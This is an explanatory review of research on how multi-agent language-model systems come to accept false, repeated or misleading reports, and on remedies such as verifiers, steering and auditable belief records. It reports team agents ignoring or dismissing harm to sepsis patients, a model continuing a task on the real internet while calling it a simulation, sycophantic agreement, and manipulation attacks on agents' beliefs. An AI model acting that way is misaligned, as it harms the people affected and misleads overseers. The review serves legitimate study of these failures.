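The fall in the first row makes the agents look more gullible than they were. Their instructions warned that one participant might be unreliable, and Yan and colleagues designed each lie so that this could be either the liar or the honest witness. The agents often couldn't tell which, so "unknown" was a sensible answer. In the turnip story, even Lucas can't contradict Hannah, because he doesn't know whether anyone moved the turnip after he saw it. Some trust in Hannah was therefore reasonable. But nobody else had seen the extra move, and the agents had been warned, so the evidence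 didn't justify a majority for the liar's location.

The true report reached the group. The three agents who had not seen the last move cited both witnesses about equally often but endorsed the false testimony much more. The share of their statements endorsing it rose to 70.7%, while the share endorsing the honest witness's testimony slipped to 25.4%.

A false report was much worse than a missing one in a further test with GPT-5.5, where the agent that had seen the last move left before the discussion began. The remaining four agents found the true location in 93 of the 120 stories when it left without giving any evidence, but in only 37 when it gave false testimony first. In the last round, honest agents still cited the absent liar's testimony in 273 statements and endorsed its location in 197 of them. When the liar stayed, more agents cited its testimony, but the final results were similar.

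Yan and colleagues also added three observers who had seen none of the events. When the observers only read the finished discussion, a majority of them chose the true location in 32 runs and the liar's location in 18. A majority of the four honest participants had chosen the true location in 31 runs and the liar's location in 51. The comparison is not exact, because a majority meant two of the three observers or three of the four participants. When the observers joined the discussion, majorities for the liar's location fell by 90% in the combined group, but majorities for the true location fell too.

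The researchers conclude that observers made the group more cautious without correcting its mistakes. But because of how the researchers designed the lies, the group could often do no better than remain uncertain.

### When repetition looks like confirmation

Hannah's claim could easily gain support as it passes through the group. Suppose Amelia repeats it without mentioning Hannah. Ella then writes that both Hannah and Amelia say the turnip is in the bottle. Mason adds that he saw it there, which he did, but before the last move. Four of the five agents now seem to agree that the turnip is in the bottle, but none of them has seen it return there.

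Yan and colleagues traced such chains by counting the steps from each statement back to the original testimony. A statement that cites the testimony directly is one step away, and a statement that cites that statement is two. By the third round, statements that carried only the false testimony averaged 2.66 steps away, compared with 1.33 for those that carried only the true testimony. An agent that reads the latest messages may therefore find many speakers repeating the claim and little sign of where it came from.

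Suppose the odds that the turnip ended up in the bottle are initially 1 to 9, and a report that it did has a likelihood ratio of 9. Under Bayes' rule, each independent report multiplies the odds by 9, so one report makes them even and three make them 81 to 1, a probability of almost 99%. But if the second and third speakers only repeat the first, the odds should stay even. *Provenance-Aware Belief Updating in Human-AI Feedback Loops* (2026) states the general rule that a report derived only from existing evidence should leave a belief unchanged.

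Reports from one source can still add something if each contains its own errors. For example, three people who each read the same blurred photograph can catch some of each other's mistakes, but not those that come from the photograph. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, calculated the value of three agreeing reports from one source when each report is right 65% of the time:

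| Correlation between the reports' errors | Number of independent reports they are worth |
|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 |
| 0.3 | 1.7 |
| 0.6 | 1.3 |
| 1 | 1.0 |

Language models can distinguish independent reports from repeated ones when the prompt explains where each report came from. *What Counts as Evidence?* (Zhang, Jiang and Lu, 2026) compared two speakers who pass on the same record with two speakers who each have a separate record. Giving the speakers separate records changed the models' choices by 58.7 percentage points for Qwen3.5-27B, 75.0 for GPT-5.4 and 42.3 for GPT-6 Sol. Adding a second speaker who passed on the first speaker's record changed Qwen's choices by only 5.7 points. The results were not consistent across tests, and in another set-up that also varied the sources' track records and the quality of their evidence, the effect of independence on GPT-6 Sol was only 0.7 points.

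Agents often reword a claim when they relay it, and they may not say where it came from. *Copies Are Not Confirmations* (2026) tested models on false claims about invented people, so the models had little to judge by except the reports. Gemini Pro accepted 76% of the claims when it saw three identical reports, and all of them when the three reports were worded differently. Different wording doesn't show that the writers had separate evidence, so paraphrasing can make a relayed claim look better supported than it is. Llama 3.2 showed the opposite pattern, accepting 71% of the claims with identical reports and 34% with different wordings.

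Agents can also agree because they have read the same misleading material. In *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel*, Hu, He and colleagues (2026) arranged truthful social media posts to suggest rumors that the posts didn't establish. In one example, the posts mention hostages in a café and a count of 13 people. An agent concludes that multiple sources indicate 13 hostages, although the posts don't establish that everyone counted was a hostage. Twelve of 14 models accepted more than 65% of the rumors. Acceptance stayed above 50% even after a vote among five instances that had read the same posts, or after a review by another model.

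### Checks that nobody runs

A simple test can expose many false reports, but a team may test less than a single agent would. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) gave the same programming tasks to single agents and to teams of nine, in which a manager divided the work among eight programmers. One task was to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program had to catch at least 95% of cases while keeping the average cost below $1,000 per patient. It couldn't do both, so the agents had to decide which goal mattered more.

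On average, programs written by teams running on Claude Mythos Preview caught 59 percentage points fewer sepsis cases than programs written by a single agent on the same model. The gap was about 35 points for Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, and 5 points or less for the other two Claude models tested. More capable models did not always have larger gaps. On a second task, a news recommender that was supposed to avoid misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points.

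Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, the tendency to do less about a problem when others could deal with it. They had another model read the transcripts and record whether any agent had tested the complete program on real data, noticed harm to patients, or tried to fix it. Teams running on Mythos Preview did all three less often than single agents, although nine agents had the opportunity. Some agents that noticed harm acknowledged it but left it to someone else. Others argued that it didn't need fixing, or ignored it.

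Across all five models, the share of sepsis cases caught was 24 percentage points higher for single agents than for teams. Adjusting for whether anyone had tested the program, noticed harm and tried to fix it reduced the gap to about 4 points. This suggests, but does not prove, that these behaviors explain most of the gap, because they were not randomly assigned. On the news recommender, the same behaviors accounted for only 16% of the gap, and that share was not statistically significant.

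The programmers in these teams couldn't message each other, so the results don't show agents believing a teammate's false claims. A mistake could survive because each agent finished its own part and nobody tested the whole program. Staying within an assigned task is often sensible, since an agent that edits its teammates' work without permission can cause other problems. But if every agent stays within its task, a report that the work is finished may mean only that each agent finished its own part.

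### A false premise in the instructions

False information can also come from the way a task is set up, with no partner involved. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) examines test runs in which the instructions told single instances of Claude models that they were in a simulation without internet access, although a configuration mistake had connected them to the real internet. Claude Mythos 5 kept describing its surroundings as simulated despite growing evidence that they were real. When researchers showed the outputs it had received, one at a time, to separate instances of the same model, those instances judged 79% of them to be from real systems. During the run, the model had clearly recognized such evidence in only about 1% of its actions. The comparison is not exact, because the researchers asked the separate instances directly, whereas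 the original had not addressed the question in 27% of its actions. Anthropic attributes the behavior partly to biased reasoning that favored continuing the task, so trust in the instructions may not be the whole explanation. In follow-up tests, stronger hints that the surroundings were real made the model more likely to mention the possibility, but it mostly changed course only when told unambiguously that they were.

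## What reduces unwarranted acceptance

A remedy for unwarranted acceptance can fail because agents still accept false reports or because they start to reject true ones. An agent could avoid accepting any false report by rejecting everything its partner tells it, but then it couldn't solve a task that depends on the partner's information.

Suppose that in each of 100 maze games, B tells A that a hidden cell is open, and B is right in 90 of them. If A always believes B, it steps into 10 walls. If a remedy makes A reject 5 of the 10 false reports but also 9 of the 90 true ones, A steps into 5 walls and takes 14 detours. With the earlier penalties of 100 points for a wall and 10 for a detour, the remedy reduces A's total loss from 1,000 points to 640. But if the penalty for a wall were also 10 points, the remedy would raise the loss from 100 to 190, and A would do better to keep believing B.

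Telling agents to aim for correct answers isn't enough, since that instruction didn't significantly reduce harmful switches in Wynn and colleagues' debates. Researchers have tried or proposed these other remedies:

| Remedy | When it acts | Tested on | Did the test count true claims rejected? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A clear opening message | Before any reports | Pairs of agents in mazes | Only indirectly, through the final score |
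| Checking actions against the rules | Before an agent acts | Puzzle games, including some with people | No, because agents shared almost no false information |
| Diagnostic questions | When a description is used | Recorded human dialogues | Partly, as false alarms about ambiguity |
| Steering | While the model writes | Spot-the-difference | A separate study with other kinds of sources did |
| Labels for sycophantic teammates | When agents compare answers | Group discussions of exam questions | No, because the user was always wrong |
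| Auditable belief records | Before an agent stores a claim | A prototype, against deception and attacks | Yes |

### Fixing the coordinates in the first message

Misunderstandings are easiest to prevent before either agent has relied on one. In the maze study, o3 opened by naming its coordinate format, listing every cell on its map and asking about the hidden ones. Davidson and colleagues used a method they call relay inference to test how much such an opening helps.

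The researchers took dialogues in which o3 sent the first message to a weaker model, and kept only the first two, four, six or eight messages. Another copy of the weaker model then replaced o3, and the two copies finished the game. When two messages were kept, o3 had written only one. The researchers ran at least 100 games for each pairing and each handover point.

A single message from o3 substantially improved the results of both weaker models, gpt-4.1-mini and Google's gemini-2.5-flash-lite. Without help, pairs of these models averaged 0.39 and 0.36. O3 couldn't have revealed the route, because it had seen only its own half of the map when it wrote the message.

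The researchers also tried the reverse, starting with two weak models and bringing in o3 later. This helped less, and o3 had more trouble rescuing the game the longer the weak models had been talking. Davidson and colleagues suspect that o3 was imitating the style of the conversation it joined. O3 also had to work with what the weak models had already told each other, including any false reports.

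The scores don't show which part of o3's message helped. The message settles the coordinates and lists cells that the weaker model might have misread if it had listed them itself. Either could explain the improvement. Developers might get some of the benefit without a stronger model by instructing every agent to open this way, but the relay experiment didn't test that.

A good opening also doesn't help an agent recognize a false report. O3's partner still has to trust the listed cells, and if o3 had misread one, a clear, orderly list would have made the mistake easy to believe. The remedy is unlikely to make agents too suspicious, though, because a pair that rejected true reports would rarely find the goal and its score would fall.

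### Checking an action before taking it

*Communication and Verification in LLM Agents towards Collaboration under Information Asymmetry* (Peng, Ma and colleagues, 2025) uses the environment as a check. In its game, two agents sit on opposite sides of a table and must put four to six objects into the right bins. Each agent can reach only two of the four bins and knows only some of the rules about where the objects belong, such as that two objects share a bin. On each turn, an agent can move an object, share a rule or ask for information.

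The researchers added a verifier, an ordinary program that checks what an agent is about to do. The agent writes four candidate actions. The verifier rules out those that are physically impossible, repeat information the partner already has, or conflict with what the agent knows about the objects, and the agent takes the first valid one. The verifier also combines rules. For example, if the bear shares a bin with the car and the car shares a bin with the cup, the bear must share a bin with the cup, even if neither agent has written this.

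Peng and colleagues trained several small models to play under four sets of communication rules and tested them on 300 new games. These are the success rates for Llama-3.1-8B:

| What the agents could do | Without the verifier | With the verifier |
|---|---|---|
| Ask and share freely | 58.7% | 89.3% |
| Ask, and share only when asked | 56.7% | 82.7% |
| Share, but not ask | 37.0% | 65.3% |
| Neither | 84.7% | 94.3% |

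(In the last row, the model acted without writing out its reasoning first, which worked better when it couldn't communicate.)

The verifier improved every model under every set of rules, by about 10 to 40 percentage points. It also worked on larger games than the models had trained on. In games with seven or eight objects, agents that could ask and share succeeded 76% of the time with the verifier and 31% without it. In the main test, these agents misapplied a rule in 14% of steps with the verifier, down from 28% without it.

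Agents did better when they could only ask than when they could only share. Volunteering information worked for o3 in its opening message, but o3 can describe its whole map at once. Each message in this game carries one rule and uses up a turn, so an agent that shares has to guess which rule its partner needs. When agents could only share, 79% of the information they shared was redundant.

The last row of the table is more surprising, since agents that couldn't communicate did best. They succeeded partly by finding out where objects belonged through trial and error. This wasn't safe in the maze, but a wrong placement in this game only loses a turn.

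Trial and error also made the agents harder to work with. Peng and colleagues had 30 people play 360 games with the trained agents. People succeeded about as often with agents that could ask and share (92%) as with agents that could do neither (91%), and needed about 19 steps with both. But the silent agents made more placements that the game rejected (3.6 per game, compared with 1.9), and people found their behavior more confusing. People also kept trying to communicate with the silent agents, about three times per game, although they never got a reply.

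The verifier is good evidence that outside checks can help an agent avoid its own mistakes, but it doesn't show that they protect the agent from a partner's. The agents almost never shared a wrong rule when their partner asked. If one had, the verifier could have made matters worse, because it would presumably have treated the false rule as part of the agent's knowledge and discarded actions that conflicted with it.

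A developer could apply the same logic to incoming reports instead. If B's report contradicts what follows from A's own rules, a program can flag the conflict before A accepts the report. In the maze, the program could work out that the cell next to the goal must be open and flag any report that it is a wall. It still couldn't test a report about a cell that might be either open or a wall. Checks also take time, and in the tests of reliance on partners, models already made some checks that weren't worthwhile.

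### Questions an agent can answer from its own view

When no program can test a claim, an agent may still find signs of trouble in its own evidence. *From Propositional to Perceptual Asymmetry* (Zhu, Rim and Pustejovsky, 2026) proposes four questions for finding them. The questions build on frictive policy optimization, which trains models to interrupt a conversation when understanding is doubtful. One part of the trained model decides whether to ask, check or object, and another part writes the message. Earlier versions of the method assumed that everyone could see the same scene. The paper adapts it to people or agents with different views, so each question uses only what one participant can see.

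| Problem | What the agent should ask itself | A case in the maze |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty | Does my evidence point to one thing, or to several? | "(1,2)" could be the cell to the right of the start or the one below it |
| Contradiction | Does anything on my map fit everything my partner has described? | My partner reports a wall at (1,2), where my map shows an open cell |
| Hazard | Is either of us acting confidently on an interpretation I have reason to doubt? | We are about to move, although our lists of walls conflict |
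| Unflagged ambiguity | Does the phrase I am using or accepting identify one thing, and if not, have I pointed this out? | I am writing coordinates without stating which number is the row |

Asking any of these questions could have kept the two grok-3 agents from walking into the wall. But an agent has to ask the question, answer it correctly and act on the answer, and Zhu and colleagues tested only whether models can answer.

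The study used 200 mentions of landmarks from the human map dialogues described earlier. In half of them, the landmark appeared twice on one map and the listener had picked the wrong one or hadn't settled on either. The other half were of ordinary landmarks that both people understood. GPT-5, Qwen3.6-35B and Llama-4-Scout then answered different questions depending on which maps they had.

Given only the speaker's map, the three models judged whether the speaker's phrase could fit more than one thing on it, and each was right in at least 92.6% of the difficult cases. Given both maps, they judged whether the two people meant the same landmark, and none was right in more than 43% of the difficult cases. On the ordinary landmarks, the models did at least as well with the speaker's map as with both, so they weren't just calling everything ambiguous. Their accuracy there ranged from 81% for Llama-4-Scout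 to 96% for Qwen3.6-35B.

Zhu and colleagues conclude that having the right view matters more than having every view. However, the two conditions used different questions as well as different maps, and the question about the speaker's map is much easier. Its correct answer is yes whenever that map has two copies of the landmark, so counting the copies is enough to get every case right. A fair comparison would use the same question with one map and with both.

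The question a model is asked probably matters more than which maps it sees. In the earlier tests, Qwen3-VL-8B also did badly when it saw only the speaker's map and had to judge whether the two people meant the same landmark. That was a smaller model and a different selection of cases, but the result suggests that hiding one map isn't enough and that the model also needs a specific question, such as whether its map has a second parked van. This fits the finding that small models made better use of a peer's track record when they had to assess it as a separate step.

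A second test looked for misunderstandings that people later repaired. A model worked out what a phrase meant on each map separately, and a program flagged the phrase if the two answers differed. With both GPT-5 and a smaller model, Gemma-4-31B, this caught all 13 that people soon resolved. When the models received both maps together, GPT-5 flagged 12 and Gemma flagged 5.

These figures don't account for false alarms. A program that flagged every phrase would also have found all 13. The method also needs access to both maps, so an agent in the conversation couldn't use it on its own, although a supervising program could.

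Zhu and colleagues also studied how the people in these dialogues handled trouble, and their results suggest that a trained agent should learn to ask precise questions rather than more questions. In a separate collection of dialogues, in which pairs had to agree on a dot that both could see, the pairs that failed talked for longer and hedged more than those that succeeded.

An agent should also remember an ambiguity after resolving it. When a landmark appeared twice on one map, people reached an understanding and then lost it in 38.9% of the sequences of mentions that the researchers followed, compared with 9.9% for ordinary landmarks. The earlier repairs had usually worked, but reusing the same phrase caused trouble again. In the maze, asking once what "(1,2)" means may not be enough if either agent later returns to its old convention.

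### Steering a model away from agreement

An agent that has noticed a conflict may still not mention it. Steering tries to change this inside the model. As a model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, called activations. A steering vector is another list of the same length that represents a direction in which those numbers tend to move when the model behaves in a certain way. A common way to find one is to compare the activations for sycophantic replies with those for similar replies that aren't sycophantic:

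```
v               = average activation (sycophantic) − average activation (not sycophantic)
new activation  = old activation − α × v
```

Here v is the steering vector, and α sets how strongly to apply it. Subtracting the vector while the model generates text should make sycophantic replies less likely without further training.

Sarkar and colleagues learned their vector from general examples of sycophancy unrelated to their spot-the-difference game, so it can't have taught the models a trick specific to the game. When steered with it, the models overlooked evidence in their own image less often, and their reports were more faithful to what they could see.

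However, steering in Shapira and colleagues' tests also made models less willing to accept credible claims, so a steered agent may reject more of its partner's true reports. Sarkar and colleagues' game would be a good test of this, because some of its image pairs are identical. If a steered agent started to say that identical images differ, it would have become contrary instead of vigilant. Researchers would need to measure this at several values of α, since a setting that removes most of the unwarranted agreement may also remove agreement that the evidence supports.

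Steering also can't supply an observation that the model doesn't have. In *Uncertainty, Not Concealment*, neither steering models nor forcing them to choose a verdict ever got them to report that a chest X-ray contradicted its text. The models paid less attention to the image when it didn't match the text. The paper therefore recommends sending the model back to the image and getting it to express its uncertainty, rather than trying to force out an answer it is supposedly hiding. This proposal is based on one kind of image, and the detailed internal tests used only one model.

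Steering also requires developers to change a model's activations as it runs, which they usually can't do with a commercial model they reach over the internet.

### Labels for teammates that give in easily

In a larger team, an agent must also decide how much weight to give a teammate's agreement. Kasprova, Parulekar and colleagues (2026), in *Too Polite to Disagree*, tested whether warning agents about sycophantic peers helps. Six models with 3 to 32 billion parameters discussed multiple-choice questions on subjects such as law and biology. A user claimed that a particular answer was correct, and each model judged whether the user was right. Over several rounds, the models could read one another's latest verdicts and change their own.

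The researchers first measured each model's sycophancy on a separate set of questions. One of their measures looks at cases where a model, asked neutrally, gives a different answer from the user's:

```
sycophancy = cases where the model then agrees with the user / all such cases
```

This requires knowing only whether the model changed its position, not what the correct answer is. During the discussion, each agent received a label for every peer, ranging from "least sycophantic" to "very sycophantic."

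The most effective labels raised the accuracy of the majority verdict by 10.5 percentage points, and by about 14 points on 15 new subjects. The weakest model, Llama-3B, gained the most, at 22 points. Accuracy fell during the discussion without labels, but rose and then leveled off with them. Agents also changed whom they followed. With labels, the share of Llama-3B's position changes that matched the previous verdict of Llama-8B, another model prone to sycophancy, fell from 21% to 10%.

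Kasprova and colleagues also tried random labels to check that the real ones mattered. The random labels reduced sycophancy less, but they seem to have helped somewhat, so part of the benefit may come from any warning that peers can be sycophantic. The explanation of the labels also mentioned cases in which a peer had supported a user's "incorrect stance," which could have made agents doubt the user this time too.

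The user was wrong about every question, so an agent that rejected every claim the user made would have scored 100%. The experiment can't show whether labels make agents better at judging claims or only more likely to reject them. Repeating it with a user who is right half the time would settle this.

A single label also doesn't show that a sycophantic peer's disagreement can be stronger evidence than its agreement. Suppose the peer agrees with 90% of a user's true claims and 60% of the false ones. Its agreement has a likelihood ratio of only 0.9/0.6 = 1.5 in favor of the claim, so other agents should mostly ignore it. It disagrees with 40% of false claims and only 10% of true ones, so its disagreement has a ratio of 4 against the claim, and other agents should pay attention to it. An agent that takes "very sycophantic" to mean "unreliable" would discount the disagreement along with the agreement.

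The agents in this experiment all saw the same question, and they were sycophantic toward the user, not one another. In a team with private information, a teammate that gives in easily could still be the only one that saw the turnip move. The other agents would need to know how accurately it reports what it sees, as well as how easily others can persuade it to change its report.

### Keeping a record of every change of belief

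A team can also slow the spread of false reports by controlling what its agents store and pass on. In *Auditable Belief Updates as a Missing Safety Layer for LLM-Powered Multi-Agent Systems*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) propose that every agent keep an explicit record of its beliefs, meaning the claims it stores and acts on. Each entry includes how strongly the agent holds the claim, how uncertain it is, what evidence supports it and how reliable the source is.

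Before a partner's message can change this record, a language model turns it into a proposed change with links to the evidence for it. A program then traces the evidence back to its original source and counts several messages from the same source as one. It can accept the change, reduce it, reject it, or hold it until someone verifies it. If two agents repeated Hannah's claim about the turnip, the record would still show one witness. The program also adds up changes over time, so many small changes can't move a belief further than the evidence allows.

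The proposal limits how far one message can move a belief:

```
largest change allowed = η × Q × (1 − u) × (1 − r)
```

Q is the quality of the evidence and u is the agent's uncertainty about the claim, both from 0 to 1. r measures signs of pressure in the message, such as urgency or appeals to authority, and η (eta) sets the overall scale. If η is 1, Q is 0.5, u is 0.4 and r is 0.2, the strength of a belief can change by at most 0.24. If a message would raise it from 0.3 to 0.8, the program raises it only to 0.54.

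This formula could stop an agent from believing reports it should accept. The more uncertain the agent is, the less its belief can change, although an uncertain agent usually has the most to learn from a good report. For example, with η at 1, strong evidence (Q = 0.9), no pressure and high uncertainty (u = 0.9), the agent's belief can change by at most 0.09. In the earlier example of a hidden cell, a report from a partner with a 10% error rate should have raised A's belief from 70% to 95%. A higher η would allow that change, but it would also loosen the limit on every other claim.

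Most of the proposal is still a design, but Li and colleagues built a prototype and tested parts of it. In one test, GPT-4o-mini decided over four rounds whether to approve changes to its beliefs. Some sequences of messages were attacks that repeated a claim from one source in several forms or gradually shifted its meaning. Others were legitimate, including corrections from trusted sources. The researchers matched the two kinds on the number of apparent sources, the evidence and the stated reliability.

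| Safeguard | Attacks that succeeded (of 240) | Legitimate changes blocked (of 219) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 74 | 0 |
| A list of trusted sources | 24 | 0 |
| A program trained to judge sources | 20 | 10 |
| The full prototype | 0 | 0 |
| The prototype without its checks for shared sources and accumulated changes | 74 | 0 |

The last row shows that the prototype's benefit came entirely from those two checks, since without them it did no better than no safeguard. The perfect result warrants some caution because the attacks were the kinds these checks are designed to catch. The prototype also depends on accurate information about where each message came from, and the researchers have not yet tested it with forged sources.

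In a harder test, the prototype had to decide whether to let through a model's responses to 1,013 deceptive requests and 1,013 harmless ones, each with an image. The researchers also varied how readily it blocked responses, choosing each setting with some of the harmless requests and testing it with others.

| Safeguard | Unsafe responses to deceptive requests | Harmless requests blocked |
|---|---|---|
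| None | 67.9% | 0% |
| A yes-or-no check by a language model | 3.7% | 25.1% |
| Prototype, fixed rule | 8.2% | 2.5% |
| Prototype, moderate setting | 6.7% | 3.0% |
| Prototype, strict setting | 1.8% | 18.7% |

The yes-or-no check leads to fewer unsafe responses than the fixed rule, but it blocks ten times as many harmless requests. The prototype's strict setting does better than the yes-or-no check on both measures, so the prototype is better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones, not just blocking more or fewer requests overall. Another language model decided which responses were unsafe, and a second judge agreed with it only 82% of the time, so small differences in the table may not mean much.

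Neither test involved a partner that makes an honest mistake. When an agent misreads its map, its message has a genuine source and shows no sign of pressure, so a program that looks for manipulation is unlikely to stop it. A record could still have helped the two grok-3 agents. Agent 1 would have needed evidence to store the claim that the cell below the start was open, and its map showed only a question mark there. But the record might not have revealed that the agents were using different coordinates, because each could have supported its claim about "(1,2)" with a real symbol on its own map.
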